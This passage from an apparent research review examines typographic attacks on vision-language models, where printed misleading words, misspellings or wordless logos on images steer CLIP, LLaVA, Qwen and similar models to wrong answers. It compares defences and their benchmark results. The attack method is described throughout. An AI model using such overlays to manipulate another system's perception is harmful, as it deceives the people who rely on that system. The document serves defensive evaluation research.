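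DecoyBench suggests that how visible something is to people is a poor guide to whether a model will use it. A large, soft watermark that anyone can read might have little effect if there are sharper details on top of it. Thin lettering could matter more than its size suggests. Because DecoyBench tests reading rather than classification, it doesn't show that a model prefers sharp text to a softly lit object.

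### How wordless symbols act inside a model

Researchers know far less about how wordless symbols affect a model than about how words do. Examples from Qraitem's team suggest that colours and themes matter, but this evidence comes from observing the model's answers. Neither of the two studies that removed attention heads tested logos.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* offers some indirect evidence. CLIP has neurons for brands, for religions and their symbols, and for regions of the world. To study one neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the team labelled over 400 images without knowing how strongly each had activated it. Flags were rare among these images but gave strong evidence for the region, while the British flag pushed the neuron's activation below zero. If a flag and a country's name act on the same neuron, a red-and-white design could push CLIP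 towards "Japan" much as the word does. However, nobody has shown this by changing such a neuron while the model classifies a photograph with a symbol on it.

The closest thing to a causal test comes from a different task. In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative models report text in logos that contain no words. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 reported text for 53% to 66% of the logos. For example, models answered "McDonald's" when shown the golden arches, and often stated that the name was visible. Instructing the models to extract only visible text did not solve the problem.

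The team then looked for the cause in LLaVA-1.6's projection layer. They averaged its output vectors over each image and trained a simple classifier to predict from the average whether the model would invent text. Of the several thousand dimensions, they set the 32 that the classifier used most to zero in every vector. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen dimensions. According to the paper, removing the selected dimensions substantially reduced the invented text but preserved the model's ability to read real text.

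This suggests that a symbol can reach the language model in a form that resembles a written brand name. But the symbol and the written name can't depend entirely on the same dimensions, or the change would have damaged reading too. A model that answers "McDonald's" has recognised the logo correctly and is wrong only about whether letters are present, so the mistake is also different from misclassifying a photograph.

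Li and colleagues also conclude that circular logos cause the most invented text, but their experiment doesn't establish whether shape matters. The differences from other shapes were only about 2 to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 50 to 200 logos in each condition.

The methods for studying text could also be used to study symbols. One could remove the heads that carry text in a CLIP model, then retest the model with the wordless symbols and misspelt words from the web-artifact search. If the misspellings lost most of their effect and the symbols kept theirs, the two would depend on different parts of the encoder. If both became weaker, the heads would be responding to something broader than writing, perhaps any sharp-edged graphic on a photograph.

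## Can prompts or changes to a model reduce the effect?

Better prompt wording alone can recover many of CLIP's right answers. Unlike removing the attention heads that carry text, changing the prompt doesn't require access to a model's internals.

### Fuller descriptions for CLIP

Cheng and colleagues printed a random wrong class name on 500 ImageNet pictures and had CLIP classify them using two sets of candidate captions. For a dog with "cat" printed on it, the plain set contained "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat". The fuller set added captions describing a dog with "cat" written on it and a cat with "cat" written on it. With the fuller set, accuracy improved by 30% for the base version of CLIP and by 58% for the large one. The team doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If they are, the large model must have started at 42% or lower, which is plausible, since OpenAI's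 ViT-L-14 scored 40% on SCAM.

Since CLIP's image vector doesn't depend on the class texts, the information needed to recognise the dog must have been in it all along, together with information about the word. Splitting the similarity score into an object part and a written part shows why the new texts help. Ideally, both of the added texts have the same written part, "cat", so it cancels out when CLIP compares them:

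$$v \cdot t_{\text{dog, "cat"}} - v \cdot t_{\text{cat, "cat"}} = v_{\text{object}} \cdot (t_{\text{dog}} - t_{\text{cat}}).$$

A real text encoder won't separate the two roles this neatly, but the printed word should at least stop favouring only one answer.

This defence requires whoever writes the texts to know which word is on the image. Otherwise, a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 999,000 texts to pair every object with every wrong class name, and it would still have no text for "meow" or "J^P^N". Text-recognition software could supply the word, but the defence would then depend on that software reading it correctly.

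### Asking for a description first

A generative model can describe the image before it answers. Cheng and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-1.5 on TypoD. The accuracies below are averages over the four tasks. The paper gives the first average as 87.3%, but the four results average 87.5%.

| Prompt | No added text | Misleading text | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.5% | 45.2% | 42.3 |
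| Focus on visual aspects and answer directly | 88.6% | 57.0% | 31.6 |
| Describe the image, then answer | 93.4% | 69.3% | 24.1 |
| Describe its visual aspects in detail, then answer | 92.8% | 73.1% | 19.7 |
| The same, with a second round of description | 92.3% | 74.0% | 18.2 |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 92.0% | 78.1% | 13.9 |

Telling the model to ignore text did little by itself, reducing the loss only from 31.6 to 30.1 points when the model had to answer directly. When the model first wrote a simple description of the image, the same instruction reduced the loss from 24.1 to 15.7 points. One likely reason is that the description, such as "a dog on a sofa", becomes part of the text the model uses to answer and can counteract the printed word.

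Even with the best prompt, accuracy fell by 20 points in commonsense reasoning and 19 in counting, compared with 11 for objects and 6 for colours. Descriptions also helped LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP, but on images without added text, a single round lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on colours from about 87% to 77%.

Later results are more mixed. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-round method on TypoD with two answer options per question. On images with misleading text, the method raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 13B from 48.5% to 73.3%, much as in the original experiment, and that of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 73.9% to 86.7%. But the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 62.2% to 58.3%, and by 10 points on images without added text. This may be because the smaller model writes less useful descriptions. The method also roughly doubles the time needed for an answer.

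### Describing logos and symbols

Qraitem and colleagues used text recognition to extract words. Because a logo has no exact wording to copy into a prompt, they also used a separate detector to find logos and symbols and a captioning model to describe them. For contrastive models, they appended the descriptions to the class texts. For LLaVA, they asked the model to describe any text or graphics on the image. In their supplement, the caption for a hazard symbol is "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol", which is meant to name the graphic without suggesting a class.

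The reported reduction in attack success rates was at most 15% "relative to standard prompts", which could mean 15 percentage points or 15% of the original rate. If an attack worked on 80% of images, a 15-point drop would leave 65% and a 15% relative drop would leave 68%. The difference hardly matters in practice, because most attacks would still succeed either way.

The reduction was smallest for wordless symbols, which Qraitem and colleagues conclude are more insidious because they don't depend on text. The way CLIP compares texts may explain this more specifically. If the overlay is "senors", every class text can include that string, so the overlay no longer favours only "senior". But a caption such as "a red and white circle" doesn't mention Japan, so the symbol can still favour the text that does. Wordless symbols also had the lowest initial success rates, so they had less room for a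 large drop.

In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested this kind of prompt on four generative models. Each model first checked the image for suspicious text or logos, then answered with those findings available. The table gives accuracy on 8,558 images with misleading text. The last column shows results for the team's own method, QuISE, which edits the image.

| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | Edited image |
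|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

The inspection prompt corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors that the misleading text had caused, and it turned 2% to 13% of the correct answers into wrong ones. On SCAM's handwritten notes, it raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 78.7% to 89.4% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 92.9% to 86.9%. Asking models to look for suspicious text may increase some models' attention to it.

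### Replacing the text in the image

QuISE, the method in the last column, needs no access to a model's internals either. The model and a text-recognition program locate text in the image that might affect the answer to the question. An image editor then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with words unrelated to the question or the picture and using different words in each copy. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer for the original image.

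The agreement rule protects questions about text. If someone asks what a shop sign says, the two edited copies have different signs and should produce different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 such questions. Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its original score when QuISE used two edited copies, but only 40% when it trusted a single copy.

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of errors caused by misleading text and turned about 1% or less of correct answers into wrong ones. It caused no loss of accuracy on three sets of ordinary photographs. But it edits only text, so a photograph with a symbol and no text would pass through unchanged.

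### A learned prefix for class names

Users of CLIP can also learn a better prompt from examples instead of writing one. Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) puts an artificial word before each class name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog". The prefix is a vector, trained on labelled images so that the class prompts still match the objects in an image but are less affected by any writing in it. The image vector stays the same.

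*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reran the method in 2026 on five CLIP encoders. In the table below, accuracy with misleading text is the average over four test sets, and accuracy on clean images comes from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Misleading text | With prefix | Clean images | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.8% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
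| ViT-L | 56.4% | 70.9% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| ViT-H | 51.4% | 66.3% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| ViT-g | 54.8% | 62.7% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| ViT-bigG | 55.3% | 64.6% | 85.3% | 85.4% |

Accuracy on clean images falls by at most 0.6 points, and two encoders improve slightly. On images with added text, accuracy rises by about 15 points for the three smaller encoders and 8 or 9 for the two largest. Since the image vectors did not change, these gains are further evidence that CLIP encodes the object even when it predicts the written word.

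Changing the attention heads that carry text now defends CLIP better than the prefix does. Averaged over the same encoders and test sets, it reached 76%, compared with 67% for the prefix. Lu and colleagues also tested the prefix on OpenAI's ViT-B-32, where it corrected 39% of the errors caused by misleading text. A prefix works only with the encoder it was trained for. It also needs a list of class names to attach to, which an open question to a generative model doesn't provide.

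### Interpolating weights and filtering data

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower task, could teach a model to resist misleading words, but it can also damage what the model already does well. Ilharco and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Patching Open-Vocabulary Models by Interpolating Weights*. Their method, PAINT, fine-tunes the model on the task it does badly and then mixes the old and new weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the final model uses

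$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the mixing proportion, not opacity. The model is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and fully fine-tuned at $\alpha = 1$. The aim is an intermediate value that keeps most of the new ability and loses little of the old. Finding it requires testing several values, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so accuracy may not change in proportion to $\alpha$. PAINT changes the image encoder, so in principle it could remove information that a fixed vector would have kept.

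The 2026 comparisons that retested the learned prefix did not test PAINT's interpolation method, although one used PAINT's 110 photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes as a test set. It is therefore unclear how interpolation compares with newer defences on current models.

Filtering the training data would address the problem earlier. T-MARS, by Maini and colleagues (2023), removes images whose text only repeats the caption. Such a filter would drop a title card captioned with its own title but keep a street scene that happens to include a shop sign. Targeting these images makes sense because Lin's team found that text in training images does little harm to object recognition unless the captions repeat it. But better object recognition on clean images would not show that a model resists overlays. Measuring that would require training two models on the same pool, one with the filter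 and one without, and testing both on a set such as SCAM. The filter would also remove many of the examples from which a model learns to read.

### When the question is about the text

A model that ignores all text in images can't answer questions that depend on that text. For example, a driver's assistant that ignores writing won't mistake a box labelled "pedestrian" for a person, but it can't read road signs. A test with questions only about objects won't reveal this problem, because a model that can't read at all may get a perfect score.

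Waseda and colleagues built RIO-Bench to measure both abilities on the same scenes. They started with photographs from TextVQA, which come with questions about their text. Another dataset, Open Images, lists the objects in the same photographs, so the team could add a question about an object to each one. They tested both questions with and without misleading text, which gives four conditions for each of 3,166 test images. If the reading questions used different photographs, a model might do worse on them only because those images were harder.

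For the object question, the model picks from four options, and the printed word is one of the wrong ones. In an open-ended version, the model lists the objects in the image. For the reading question, a language model wrote a plausible but wrong phrase, such as "Go" where the sign reads "Stop". The added text never covers existing text, and the team kept the wrong phrases some distance from the text the model has to read.

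The team also fine-tuned each model in two ways, with 16,000 examples each time. The first used only object questions, with misleading words on the images. The second used an equal mix of object and reading questions, all with misleading text. Each cell below gives accuracy on multiple-choice object questions with misleading text, then accuracy on reading questions without it.

| Model | Original | Description prompt | Trained on objects only | Trained on both |
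|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.7%, 49.5% | 71.4%, 46.1% | 98.1%, 30.3% | 97.9%, 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.3%, 54.5% | 78.7%, 50.5% | 97.6%, 15.3% | 97.0%, 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.9%, 84.6% | 76.1%, 71.4% | 99.0%, 80.9% | 98.5%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.4%, 84.0% | 64.0%, 72.1% | 98.7%, 68.5% | 98.7%, 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.2%, 65.5% | 73.8%, 70.0% | 98.8%, 58.5% | 98.6%, 81.3% |
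| SmolVLM 2B | 51.3%, 72.3% | 57.6%, 71.1% | 94.9%, 35.4% | 93.3%, 68.9% |

The description prompt made five of the six models worse at reading text, by 12 to 13 points for the two Qwen models. It also made Qwen3-VL worse at recognizing objects. The loss is larger for other kinds of text. Qwen2.5-VL's score on a set of questions about charts fell from 83.0% to 56.7%. Waseda and colleagues describe the prompt as telling the model to ignore all text, but the wording they print only tells it to focus on visual aspects. An explicit instruction to ignore text might cause an even larger loss.

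Training on object questions alone almost eliminated the errors about objects, but LLaVA-1.5 13B lost nearly three quarters of its reading score. The team concludes that the models learned to ignore text. They may instead have learned to answer every question with the name of an object. When asked about a computer labelled "iMac", the trained LLaVA model answered "computer monitor". Fine-tuning on the same object questions without any misleading words would show how much of the loss comes from ignoring text.

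### Can a model learn when to read?

Training on both kinds of question prevented most of the loss in reading ability. Reading scores stayed within about 3.5 points of the original or improved, although the improvement partly reflects practice, since the training and test questions came from the same collection. On diagrams, charts and documents, which the training did not include, Qwen2.5-VL's average hardly changed (85.1% before and 84.7% after). Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 7B took two and a half hours on one graphics processor, so this defence requires little computation for anyone who can modify the model.

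But the scores on object questions look too good, because misleading text should not make a question easier. After training on both, Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.0% correctly without misleading text and 99.2% with the hardest misleading words, those closest in meaning to the right answer. The printed word is always one of the wrong options, so the model probably learned to rule out whatever option it sees written on the picture, which helps most when that option is the most tempting wrong answer.

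The same pattern appears on TypoD, where each question has two options in this test. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 86.3% on the clean images and 91.7% on those with the wrong answer printed on them. The model may be rejecting whichever option is printed, in which case it would do badly on a box of apples labelled "apples". Printing the correct name on some of the images would test this. The benefit didn't transfer fully to every model, since LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy on TypoD still fell by 23 points when misleading text was added.

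The open-ended questions give better evidence of a real improvement because there are no options to rule out. An answer earns a point if a correct object is among the five class names closest to it and loses a point if the printed word is among them, so avoiding the printed word prevents a deduction but doesn't earn a point. With misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL's average score rose from 26.0 to 53.9, where the maximum is 100. Its score without misleading text was 61.5.

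Waseda and colleagues also tested which part of the model needs to change. Fine-tuning only Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder lowered its accuracy on object questions with misleading text from 65.9% to 62.3%. Fine-tuning only the language model raised it to 98.5% but lowered the reading score by 1.4 points. They conclude that the language model controls when text is used. This fits the SCAM results, in which a larger language model made better use of the same encoder. However, fine-tuning the language model could also raise accuracy by teaching it to reject whichever answer option is printed in the image.

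*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* gives the instruction to the vision encoder itself. Depending on the instruction, the same encoder can produce a vector that represents the object or one that represents the text, so it can ignore a label for one question and read it for the next. Telling it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading stickers. The user or another program still has to choose the right instruction, which is easy for "What animal is this?" and harder for "What is in this jar?", where the label may be the best evidence.
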